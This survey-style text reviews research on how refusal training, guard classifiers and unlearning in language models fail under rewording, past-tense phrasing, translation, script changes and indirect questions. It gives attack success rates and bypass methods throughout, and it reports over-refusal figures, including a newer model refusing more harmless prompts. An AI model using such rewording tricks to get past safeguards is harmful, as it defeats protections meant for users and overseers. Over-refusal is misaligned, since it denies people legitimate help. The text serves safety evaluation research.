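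For comparison, the researchers gave the original model a long system prompt based on the same principles, without fine-tuning it. Its refusal rate rose to 78.5% on the unsafe XSTest prompts, but also to 24% on the safe ones.

### Rewordings that get an answer

Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, tested whether models that refuse a harmful question also refuse natural questions close to it in meaning. They took 100 questions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. A model without safety training wrote answers to each one, and GPT-4o then wrote questions that those answers would fit, about 1,000 per original question. In the Challenger case, an answer might mention the cold morning and the rubber seal, and a new question might ask how cold weather affected the January 1986 launch. They did not tell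 GPT-4o to get around any safeguard. They also generated 1,000 ordinary paraphrases of each original question.

GPT-4o gave no unsafe answers to the 100 original questions. The table shows how many of those questions the variants succeeded on, depending on how many successes the researchers required.

| Unsafe answers required per 1,000 variants | Related questions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 89% | 67% |
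| At least 10 | 68% | 38% |
| At least 100 | 8% | 6% |

On average, about 36 of the 1,000 related questions got an unsafe answer. A user who tried one at random would usually fail, but trying all of them would nearly always produce at least one unsafe answer. The automatic judge assessed each answer against the related question, so some unsafe answers may not have fully answered the original one.

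Older models had a different pattern. GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers to 29% of the original questions, and paraphrases drew unsafe answers from it more than twice as often as related questions did. With GPT-4o, related questions drew unsafe answers more often than paraphrases did. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the newer models were trained on the original questions. If so, the training protected better against close paraphrases than against related questions on the same subject.

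Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that GPT-4o complied with 1% of harmful requests put directly, but with 88% when they tried up to 20 past-tense rewordings of each. The number of attempts matters because a rewording that worked only 10% of the time would succeed at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88% of the time. But even a single rewording, which is the fairer comparison, worked for 57% of the requests.

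Adding refusals of past-tense requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data cut the success rate of past-tense attacks from 74% to zero, even for harmful behaviors that the added examples did not cover. But it also raised the refusal rate for harmless borderline requests from 3% to 22%. With a smaller share of refusals in the data, the model refused only 6% of those harmless requests, but 24% of the attacks still worked.

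More examples of the same kind don't reliably have this effect. Wang and colleagues compared two 8-billion-parameter models, one trained on 800 harmful requests and the other on 5,000. The larger set lowered the success rate of direct requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, and of past-tense requests from 66% to 50%. But requests that used persuasion succeeded more often with the larger set (92%, up from 84%), as did requests in well-known jailbreak templates (45.5%, up from 31.5%). The larger set also contained twelve times as many harmless requests, which may have diluted the refusals.

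### Results on newer models

Tests from 2026 give mixed results on how much has changed in the models that replaced GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Ordinary rewording makes a moderate difference to whether they refuse. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) used 300 requests ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, each with two paraphrases. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 behaved consistently across the paraphrases 87–89% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so 75% of the time. In Barmina and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen3.5-27B complied with 17.1% of harmful requests put directly and an average of 25.4% across 19 kinds of rewording, including translation and persuasion.

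The gap is much wider when someone deliberately removes the warning signs from a request. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that this raised the average rate of harmful answers from 3.9% to 87.5% across ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro. They tried one revision per request, so repeated attempts don't explain the increase. However, they also moved requests into fictional settings, which is a bigger change than a paraphrase.

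None of these studies repeats the GPT-4o experiments on the same requests, so they can't show exactly how far the gap has narrowed. They suggest that refusals are now fairly stable under everyday changes of wording, and that in early 2026 refusals still depended heavily on openly alarming content.

Over-refusal has fallen on the older tests. In August 2026, Jordan ran over-refusal tests on six models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the models had little room to improve on the classic ones (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

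Jordan also examined what the remaining refusals depend on. In 265 cases, a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. When Jordan rewrote these as requests to explain the same topic, the model answered every time in 263 cases, compared with about 29 expected by chance. These requests came from outside the clearly harmful part of the test data, and for them the topic alone was evidently not enough to trigger refusal. The kind of help requested mattered more, which is closer to what a capability specification describes.

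Newer model versions are not always better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 23 of 141 biology prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, without detecting more of the harmful ones. A common measure of this ability, the share of harmful prompts refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused, fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7.

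A product's refusals may also come from something other than refusal training. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate text environments, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 each refused about 41% of the tasks. Across the four Claude models that refused, Anthropic gave a restriction on cyber content as the reason in more than 99% of cases. These refusals seem to come from a separate safeguard, so the figures are little evidence of what the models themselves learned from example requests.

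### Recognizing harm without refusing

The failures described so far look like gaps in what models learned to detect. Alternatively, a model may detect that a reworded request is harmful but not use that information when it answers. If so, developers may need training that connects refusal to the harm the model already detects, more than they need a longer list of requests.

Wang and colleagues argue for this explanation using best-of-N sampling. They normally tested the single answer a model gives when it picks the most probable token at each step. In the best-of-N test, they sampled many answers to each request and used the best one. The attack success rate for their 8-billion-parameter model fell as follows.

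| Type of request | Single answer | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 20% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 32% |
| Jailbreak template | 45.5% | 5% |

They conclude that the model knew enough about safety to refuse, but that refusal training didn't use this knowledge consistently. The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as the best answer. If one refusal among 64 answers is enough, a model that refuses only 5% of the time will pass about 96% of the time. The test would then show that the model could still refuse, but not that it refused because it recognized the harm. A comparison with harmless requests would help, since a model that refused those just as often in 64 attempts would not be distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

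Other results from the same study suggest the opposite. Wang and colleagues plotted the activations of their refusal-trained model in two dimensions. Direct harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but reworded harmful requests overlapped with them. The plot gives no sign that the model recognized the harm in the reworded requests, though the model may represent the difference in a way that such a plot doesn't show. An automated attack that keeps revising its requests succeeded against this model 96% of the time, with or without a written reminder to consider safety even in virtual situations.

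Other models provide better evidence for the rival explanation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. Summaries of its reasoning often described past-tense requests as potentially harmful, but the model then answered because the questions were about the past. Jordan also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models encode refusal separately from their assessment of harm.

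Gondil asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then sent the same request in a new conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted its behavior correctly 95.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2 88.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal but then answered in 60 cases, and predicted an answer but then refused in only three. In those 60 cases, it seems to have had information that pointed towards refusal and did not act on it. But the prediction question may have drawn attention to the possible harm, so the same information may not have been active when the model received the request alone.

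Both explanations are probably right for some requests. In Wang and colleagues' study, training a model to reason through written guidelines before answering cut the success rate of past-tense requests from 50% to 17%. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the training examples, so the improvement could have come from knowledge the model already had, knowledge the examples added, or both.

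## How safety classifiers respond to changes of wording and language

Developers also train guard models on examples, so a guard can learn the usual wording of harmful texts instead of what makes them harmful. Most guards compute a numerical score before they classify a text, so researchers can measure how much rewording the text changes the score.

### From labelled examples to a verdict

In the simplest design, a developer runs each labelled text through a language model and takes the final activations, $h$. The guard turns these into a score:

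$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $w\cdot h$ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by a weight, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until texts labelled safe score close to 1 and texts labelled unsafe score close to 0. Many guards are whole language models fine-tuned on the labels, but they can give the same kind of score.

The surrounding software then compares the score with a threshold, often 0.5. If an answer scores 0.52 and a paraphrase of it scores 0.48, the verdict changes, while a fall from 0.98 to 0.60 leaves it unchanged. Developers choose the threshold separately from training. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, uses 0.5 for requests and 0.8 for answers. A guard that scores texts well can still give poor verdicts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was the best of the tested guards at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, but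 another guard gave better verdicts on two sets of user requests.

The label flip rate measures how often paraphrasing an answer changes the classifier's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) counts an answer as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases gets a different verdict. The rate therefore rises with the number of paraphrases, just as an attack success rate rises with the number of attempts.

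### Rewording answers in English

Pinneri and Louizos tested six open guards from three families. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech data set. The same model then paraphrased its answers and discarded paraphrases that it judged to have a different meaning. They grouped the original answers by score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). The table shows the flip rate in each group.

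| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard v3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| LLaMA Guard v3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian v3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The high rates probably come from very few answers. The paper doesn't give the group sizes, but the percentages can help estimate them. When the researchers split the answers at 0.5 instead, 59.09% of LLaMA Guard 8B's unsafe verdicts flipped, which fits 13 answers out of 22 (or a multiple, such as 26 out of 44). A rate of 0.06% is only possible in a group of at least 1,500 or so, because one flip in a smaller group would be a larger percentage. So the 50% for LLaMA Guard 8B may describe 20 answers or fewer, compared with roughly 2,000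 safe ones. If 10 out of 20 answers flip, the true rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. By these estimates, paraphrasing changed this guard's verdict on only about 1% of all answers, though the flips were concentrated among those it had flagged.

Some of the flips may also be correct, because the rewording may have changed the meaning. On a benchmark of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs that Qwen called equivalent met the researchers' standard for equivalence. Accepting only Qwen's most confident judgments raised this to 92%, but missed more than nine in ten of the equivalent pairs. One of the paper's examples rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorized people in. This rewording raised LLaMA Guard's score from 0.21 to 0.90, and a different verdict seems reasonable.

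### Training for consistent scores

To make guards more consistent, Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned them without any new human labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with scores $p_i$, they chose a common target $\hat p$ and minimized the average distance from it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i-\hat p|$$

The choice of target can change which label the guard learns. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.52, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to classify all five as safe because of two high scores. The researchers' preferred method picks a percentile based on whether the scores have a long tail. Here the tail is on the high side, so the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25, and the guard learns to classify all five as unsafe. The method uses the 75th percentile when the tail is on the low side and the 40th when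 there is no clear tail.

Training towards the mean made verdicts more consistent, but partly because the guards classified nearly everything as safe, and their accuracy fell on BeaverTails, a test set with human labels. With the preferred method, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.3 percentage points for five of the six guards and hardly changed for the sixth. The average flip rate over the three groups fell from 36.1% to 14.9%.

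That average is a poor summary because it gives a few dozen answers the same weight as about 2,000. The paper's tests of temperature scaling show the problem. Temperature scaling moves every score towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can't change any verdict. Yet it cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1% by moving answers from one group to another.

Splitting the answers at 0.5 avoids this problem, but makes the consistency training look less effective. Flips among unsafe verdicts became rarer for all six guards (from 59% to 50% for LLaMA Guard 8B, and from 64% to 34% for ShieldGemma 2B). But flips among safe verdicts became more common for five of the six (from 0.5% to 1.6% for LLaMA Guard 8B, and from 0.8% to 3.6% for ShieldGemma 2B). Since there were far more safe verdicts, the total number of flips probably rose for most guards.

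Even a truly low flip rate wouldn't show that the verdicts are right. A guard that gives every paraphrase the same wrong score has a consistency loss of zero. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) reports an extreme case from medicine. A model that answers questions about chest X-rays changed its answer in only 1.5% of cases when the question was reworded, but it was ignoring the image almost every time.

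### Rewording and translating requests to agents

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) studied guards for AI agents that carry out tasks with tools such as email and banking software. Before each action, the guard receives the user's request, the history so far and the proposed action, and either allows or blocks the action. The researchers took 1,220 labelled steps from 58 user requests. They changed only the request, rewording it in English in six ways or translating it into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic. The correct label for each step stayed the same.

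They also ran a placebo, in which they changed only the spaces in the request. No reader would notice this, but it can slightly alter the tokens, and some models give different verdicts even on identical input. The placebo measures how many verdicts change for these reasons. For example, gpt-oss-120b changed 14.9% of its verdicts when a person reworded the requests and 12.7% under the placebo, so only the remaining 2.2 percentage points can be attributed to the wording.

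The table shows the results for seven of the 19 guards. The last two columns give the average change beyond the placebo, in percentage points.

| Guard | Changed under placebo | English rewordings | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | +0.5 | +2.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | +1.4 | +3.9 |
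| TS-Guard 7.6B | 4.5% | +1.4 | +3.4 |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 1.6% | +3.5 | +7.7 |

English rewording changed no general-purpose model's score by more than 1.4 points on average. It changed the score of ShieldAgent, a model trained specifically to judge agents, by 3.5. Translation had a larger effect, generally increasing for languages with less training data. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average change beyond the placebo was 1.5 points for French, 2.1 for German, 3.1 for Turkish, 4.2 for Swahili and 4.4 for Amharic.

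Changing the language of a request sometimes improved a classifier's verdicts, but more often made them worse. ShieldAgent blocked 44% of harmless steps when the requests were in English, and 4 to 8 percentage points fewer in every other language. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 5 points more of the harmless steps when the request was in Amharic, while the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the unsafe ones. A few requests accounted for much of the effect. For example, when a request to recommend a highly rated hotel in Paris was in Turkish, TS-Guard blocked 92% of the agent's steps, up from 12%.

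Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable, evidently because it judged the steps from the history and the proposed action alone. When the researchers ran it again without the user's request, it gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the model understands a request in Amharic.

The setup may also exaggerate the effect of translation for some guards. In about 60% of the steps, the history restated much of the original English request. TS-Guard and several others changed more verdicts on those steps, which suggests that they were reacting to the mismatch between the translated request and the English history. With a real Turkish user, for example, the agent's notes might be in Turkish too.

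### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One study reports flip rates of 50% or more and the other reports changes of about one point, but much of this gap comes from how the researchers counted. Pinneri and Louizos report small groups separately and count an answer as flipped if any paraphrase changes the verdict. Demirkiran and Ernstberger average over all steps and all rewordings, then subtract the placebo. LLaMA Guard 8B's flip rate over all answers is about 1%, which is not far from the later results.

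The tasks also differ. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge, whereas the agent study kept the judged action fixed and reworded the request that gave context for it. The agent study is probably an easier test of wording, because a guard can ignore the context, as Gemini did.

The agent study also used newer and often much larger models, and checked its rewordings more carefully. Two strong models compared each English version with the original, and a person then read it. Neither study ran the other's guards on its own test, so the results don't show how much of the improvement is due to better models.

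### A classifier that hardly works outside English

Pan and Wang (2026) report a sharper contrast between wording and language in *ICCU*. They trained a classifier of the simple kind described above to block questions about certain fictional authors, using English questions about those authors and about others. They compared it with their own filter, ICCU, which uses an embedding model to turn texts in many languages into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. If a new question is close enough to the examples, a language model checks it against short descriptions of the forbidden topics. The table shows the share of forbidden questions that each system blocked.

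| Version of the questions | Simple classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original English | 100% | 92.5% |
| English paraphrase | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Spanish | 71.7% | 94.0% |
| French | 49.2% | 93.8% |
| Italian | 17.0% | 93.7% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 92.5% |
| Russian | 11.3% | 94.5% |
| Chinese | 6.7% | 90.7% |

The classifier's perfect score on the original questions means little, because it had trained on them. Its 92% score on paraphrases is better evidence that it had learned something more general than exact wording, but what it had learned was mostly specific to English. Portuguese translations normally leave authors' names unchanged, so even a plain list of names would probably have caught many of the questions the classifier missed.

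The classifier also blocked at most 1% of the permitted questions in these languages. ICCU, by contrast, blocked 28% of the permitted questions in Chinese, compared with 5% or less in the other languages. Pan and Wang think the embedding model doesn't separate the two groups of questions well in Chinese.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that refusal training on many languages carried over well to languages outside the training data. The simple classifier was trained only on English examples and had only one layer of weights to adjust, so its failure doesn't show that every guard trained on examples will do as badly.

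### Which changes current guards handle

Larger multilingual guards do better, but their performance varies by language. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Qwen Guard agreed with human labels on all 50 Korean answers but on only 70% of the Swahili answers. The labelers read Korean translations, so translation errors may explain part of the gap. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes multilingual training data designed so that non-Latin script alone would not make a text look unsafe.

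Models are sometimes less safe in English than in less common languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested models' own refusals, without separate guards, and found that 22 of 61 model configurations, including all 16 of Grok's, gave unsafe answers most often in English.

Translated tests also miss much of what people actually write. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *BabelSafe* that machine translation often loses local expressions and cultural meanings, so they wrote their test directly in each language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on harmful and harmless messages that share the same words, such as a swear word that attacks a group in one sentence and praises an idea in another. In 51 of the 55 combinations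 of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two kinds of message apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters.

Some guards are also more likely to label an answer safe when it contains refusal-like wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to training data in which refusals are almost always labeled harmless.

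Current general-purpose models used as guards handle ordinary English rewording fairly well, and the strongest are also stable when a request is in German, French or Turkish. Small and specialized guards are less reliable when the language changes, especially to one with little training data. Telling a harmful use of a word from a harmless one remains difficult in most languages.

Stability under paraphrase also says little about indirect questions, because a paraphrase usually keeps the name of its subject.

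## Unlearned facts under rephrased, reversed and indirect questions

A guard model leaves the main model's knowledge in place, so the main model will answer a question that gets past the guard. Unlearning changes the main model's weights and should ideally protect against every way of asking, but in tests since 2025 it often has not. A model can stop answering the questions used in training but still reveal the same fact in a multiple-choice test, in another script, or when a user describes the event without naming it.

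### Four training objectives

Unlearning methods differ mainly in their forget term, the part of the loss computed on the forget set $D_f$. If $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer $y$ after a question $x$, gradient ascent minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so it has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of "73" from 0.01 to 0.0001 still lowers it from −4.6 to −9.2, although the model had already stopped giving the answer. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, attribute the severe loss of general ability in long training runs to this lack of a limit. Researchers often add an ordinary loss on the retain set, which is called GradDiff when combined with the forget term. Choi, Yang and Park (2026),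 in *SAUL*, propose reducing the forget term and eventually switching it off once the loss on the forget set stays above a chosen threshold.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) has a built-in limit. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, whose probabilities are $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

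This loss can't fall below zero. With $\beta=1$, it starts at 1.39 and reaches 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as probable as before. By then, each example influences the weights only about 2% as much as it would under gradient ascent. A smaller $\beta$ makes this influence fade more slowly.

Refusal tuning gives the model something else to say. It uses the ordinary training loss, with a refusal $r$ such as "I don't know" in place of the true answer:

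$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\ln p_\theta(r\mid x)\right]$$

The true answer becomes less probable only because the refusal becomes more probable. A related method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of a refusal and a true answer, and raises the probability of the refusal relative to the true answer.

JensUn, introduced by Singh and colleagues, also trains the model towards a fixed reply ("No idea"), but measures the distance from it with a bounded quantity, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The choice of loss matters most at the start of training, when the model gives the refusal a very low probability $q$. The gradient on the model's output scores then has a total absolute size of $2(1-q)$ with the ordinary loss and $q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$ with JensUn. For $q=0.001$, these are about 2 and 0.007. JensUn's retain term compares the model with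 the original model, so its gradient is zero at the start. It would therefore not counteract a large initial gradient from the forget term, and Singh and colleagues found that the model did not recover from the resulting damage.

Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's activations instead of training it on particular outputs. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the same activations in the original model. RMU minimizes

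$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\left\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\right\|^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set $D_r$. On forget-set text, the activations move towards a meaningless vector, so the later layers have little to work with. On retain-set text, they stay close to the original.

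All four formulas apply to specific strings of tokens, so they affect other phrasings of a fact only to the extent that the model happens to process those phrasings in the same way.

### The same fact in four formats

In June 2025, Ye and colleagues tested unlearned facts under different question formats with a test set called ORT. The unlearning targets were 200 famous people whom the models already knew about from their original training. The researchers trained the models on running text about these people when using gradient ascent and NPO, and on questions when using refusal tuning and DPO. They then measured the probability of the right answer in four formats: a plain question, a sentence with a blank, a multiple-choice question, and a question to be answered one character at a time. The last format matters because a model that spells out "author" uses different tokens from one that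 writes the whole word.

The table shows how far the probability fell for Llama3-8B-Instruct, relative to its level before unlearning. "Other facts" are ones the model should have kept.

| Format | Gradient ascent: target facts | Gradient ascent: other facts | Refusal tuning: target facts | Refusal tuning: other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 42% | 8% | 58% | 48% |
| Fill in the blank | 49% | 21% | 34% | 29% |
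| Multiple choice | 20% | 8% | 6% | 5% |
| Spelled-out answer | 15% | 4% | 19% | 14% |

Refusal tuning had the largest effect on plain questions, but it lowered the probability of the right answer almost as much for facts the model was supposed to keep (from 59% to 31%) as for the target facts. The model had apparently learned to refuse questions in the style of its training examples, which would also explain why results on multiple-choice questions hardly changed. DPO showed a similar pattern.

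Testing only with multiple-choice questions can also miss over-forgetting. After refusal tuning or DPO, the model did about as well as before on MMLU and TruthfulQA, two general multiple-choice tests, but clearly worse on TriviaQA, where it has to write the answer.

Gradient ascent was more selective, lowering the probability of the target facts by 42% on plain questions and that of other facts by only 8%. NPO's results were within five percentage points of gradient ascent's in every format. Both methods were much less effective on multiple-choice questions and spelled-out answers, where the model answers in tokens that the training had not suppressed.

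The multiple-choice figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because a model that knows nothing can still guess. If each question has four options, complete removal would lower the average probability of the right answer from 71% to 25%, a relative fall of 65%. Gradient ascent's 20% fall would then be nearly a third of that, and refusal tuning's 6% about a tenth. The unlearning was also incomplete in the formats closest to the training data. After refusal tuning, the model still gave the right answer to a plain question an average probability of 19%. Longer training might have narrowed the gaps between formats, but it would probably have damaged other facts more.

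On Mistral-7B, NPO cut the probability of spelled-out answers by 80% for the target facts, but also by 72% for facts the model should have kept. On multiple-choice questions, neither gradient ascent nor NPO lowered the probability of the target facts by more than 4%. Ye and colleagues' own method, a weight edit that makes the model mistake one person for another, generalized better across formats.

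### Direct, reverse and indirect questions

ORT's questions still name the person. SUITE (Peleg et al., July 2026) also varies how a question identifies its subject. It covers four topics (the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship), with 25 facts per topic and three questions per fact. A direct question names the topic and asks for the fact. A reverse question states the fact and asks for the topic, as in "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" The third is indirect, like the earlier question about the disaster of January 1986.

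Each question has ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so a method could not do well just by adapting to one model's style. The researchers asked the model each test question both alone and after three unrelated questions, which encourage it to keep answering. Another language model then judged whether each answer revealed the fact.

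A fact counts as known if any of these attempts reveals it, so adding variants can only raise the measured rate, as with attack success rates and label flip rates. In Singh and colleagues' tests, counting this way raised the rate by 31% for an untreated Llama-3.2-3B, and by up to 43% after unlearning. This method suits a developer who wants no user to learn the fact, but it gives little indication of how often an ordinary question would reveal it.

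To imitate an older kind of benchmark, Peleg and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to forget the Challenger disaster using only direct questions. The retain set contained 125 questions on related subjects, such as other space missions. The table shows the share of the 25 facts that the model still revealed. The last column shows accuracy on facts about the shuttle that the model was supposed to keep, such as the year of its first flight.

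| Method | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 16% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 12% | 8% | 0% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

Judging by direct questions alone, RMU seems to have removed all but one of the 25 facts. Adding the indirect questions raises the number of facts recovered from one to 20, and the reverse questions bring it to 25. The extra attempts alone can't explain the increase from one to 20, because the same extra attempts recovered only three more facts each for NPO and GradDiff.

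A score of 100% on the reverse questions doesn't show that RMU left every detail intact. All 25 questions ask for the same topic, so a model could get many of them right just by associating shuttle accidents with the name "Challenger". The untreated model identified the topic every time, even though it answered only 92% of the direct questions correctly. How much a reverse leak matters also depends on the target. Someone who wants to learn how long the flight lasted gains little from a question that already contains the number. But if the target is a person's medical history, a model that can name the patient from a description of the illness reveals what the developer wanted to protect.

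JensUn did best at forgetting and kept its general knowledge, but it lost every other fact about the shuttle that the original model had known. GradDiff's low rates partly reflect wider damage. Its accuracy fell from 86% to 64% on general knowledge, and from 36% to 6% on questions that only shared the form of the forget questions, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 meters.

The older style of evaluation would have hidden most of this. Its retain questions, which test knowledge the model should keep, are paraphrases of questions the model trained on. By that measure, NPO raised accuracy from 28% to 77%, because the model had learned the answers during training. On new questions about equally close subjects, accuracy fell from 36% to 21%. Training on a fuller set of questions, with reverse questions and closer retain questions, improved every method except RMU.

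### A filter on one capitalized word

RMU's results look like those of a filter on the word "Challenger". Every direct question in the training data named the Challenger disaster, and nothing in the retain set showed that the name could also appear in harmless questions. Peleg and colleagues therefore tried ten harmless questions containing the word, such as which ship gave Challenger Deep its name, which carmaker produces the Dodge Challenger, and which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger".

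After RMU, the model answered all ten with gibberish. When the researchers wrote the word in lowercase, as "challenger", it answered fluently, though many of the answers were wrong. The two spellings are different tokens, and the training had evidently tied the scrambled activations to the capitalized one. This would explain the pattern in the table, since neither the indirect nor the reverse questions contain the name. The result is close to the simple word filter in the first Challenger example, but with the filter in the model's weights.

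Capitalization affected the other methods less. JensUn's refusal appeared in six of the ten answers with the capitalized word and two of those with the lowercase one. GradDiff's answers were poor with either spelling. NPO rarely produced gibberish, but it twice mentioned the disaster without being asked about it. The test used only ten questions and one small model, so it suggests how RMU failed here but doesn't show that RMU always fails this way.

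### Unlearning in one language, asking in another

Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, studied the same problem across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught facts about invented authors to three small models (Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B), using one language at a time, and then unlearned some of the facts in that language. Since the authors were invented, it was also possible to train reference models that had never seen the removed facts. This gives a direct measure of how much access remains:

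$$R = \frac{p_{\text{U}}-p_{\text{O}}}{p_{\text{FT}}-p_{\text{O}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{FT}}$ is the average probability of the right answer after the model has learned the facts, $p_{\text{U}}$ is the probability after unlearning, and $p_{\text{O}}$ is the probability in the reference model. If these are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, then $R$ is 0.5, meaning half of the gain from learning the facts remains. The share removed is $1-R$.

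The researchers stopped each method as soon as it had removed at least 95% in the training language, so that no method could look better in other languages just because it had removed more. SimNPO in the table is a version of NPO without the frozen copy.

| Method | Removed in the same language | Removed, question translated | Removed, question and answer translated | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
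|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97% | 91% | 82% | 30% | 49% |
| GradDiff | 100% | 96% | 111% | 71% | 26% |
| RMU | 100% | 91% | 64% | 18% | 75% |

Translating only the question made a modest difference. When the answer had to be in the other language too, RMU removed 90% or more of the access in fewer than one language in five. GradDiff's average of 111% is more than full removal, because the right answers became less probable than in a model that had never learned them. In some languages, however, GradDiff removed too little. Access also remained in widely spoken languages. For RMU, the language with the most remaining access was Russian in 27 of 70 cases and English in 10.

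A large remaining share can still be a small leak. When both question and answer were in another language, learning the facts had raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.09 on average, compared with 0.82 in the original language. A model that keeps three quarters of such a small gain after unlearning might seldom answer correctly. The models' written answers are better evidence of what a user could obtain. Skow and colleagues also taught models facts in several languages at once. After unlearning in English only, about 55% of the models' answers to questions about these facts still revealed them in full. Unlearning in all six languages reduced this to 14%, but the share of gibberish rose from 3% to 17%. Skow and colleagues also propose a method, COVER, for choosing a few languages in which unlearning protects the others.

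Changing the script can matter as much as changing the language. In one example, a model had learned which genre an invented author writes in, and researchers made it unlearn this with questions in Romanized Hindi, which uses Latin letters. The answers stayed in the native script throughout.

| Script of the question | Probability of the right answer before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
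| Romanized Hindi | 0.538 | below 0.001 |
| Native script | 0.984 | 0.955 |

The question has the same words in both rows, and a Hindi speaker would read them aloud the same way. Over 16 training runs with 318 facts, unlearning also raised the loss on the right answer more when the training and test questions used the same script than when the scripts differed, by 6 units with SimNPO and 8 with RMU. A difference of 6 units corresponds to a factor of about 400 in probability.

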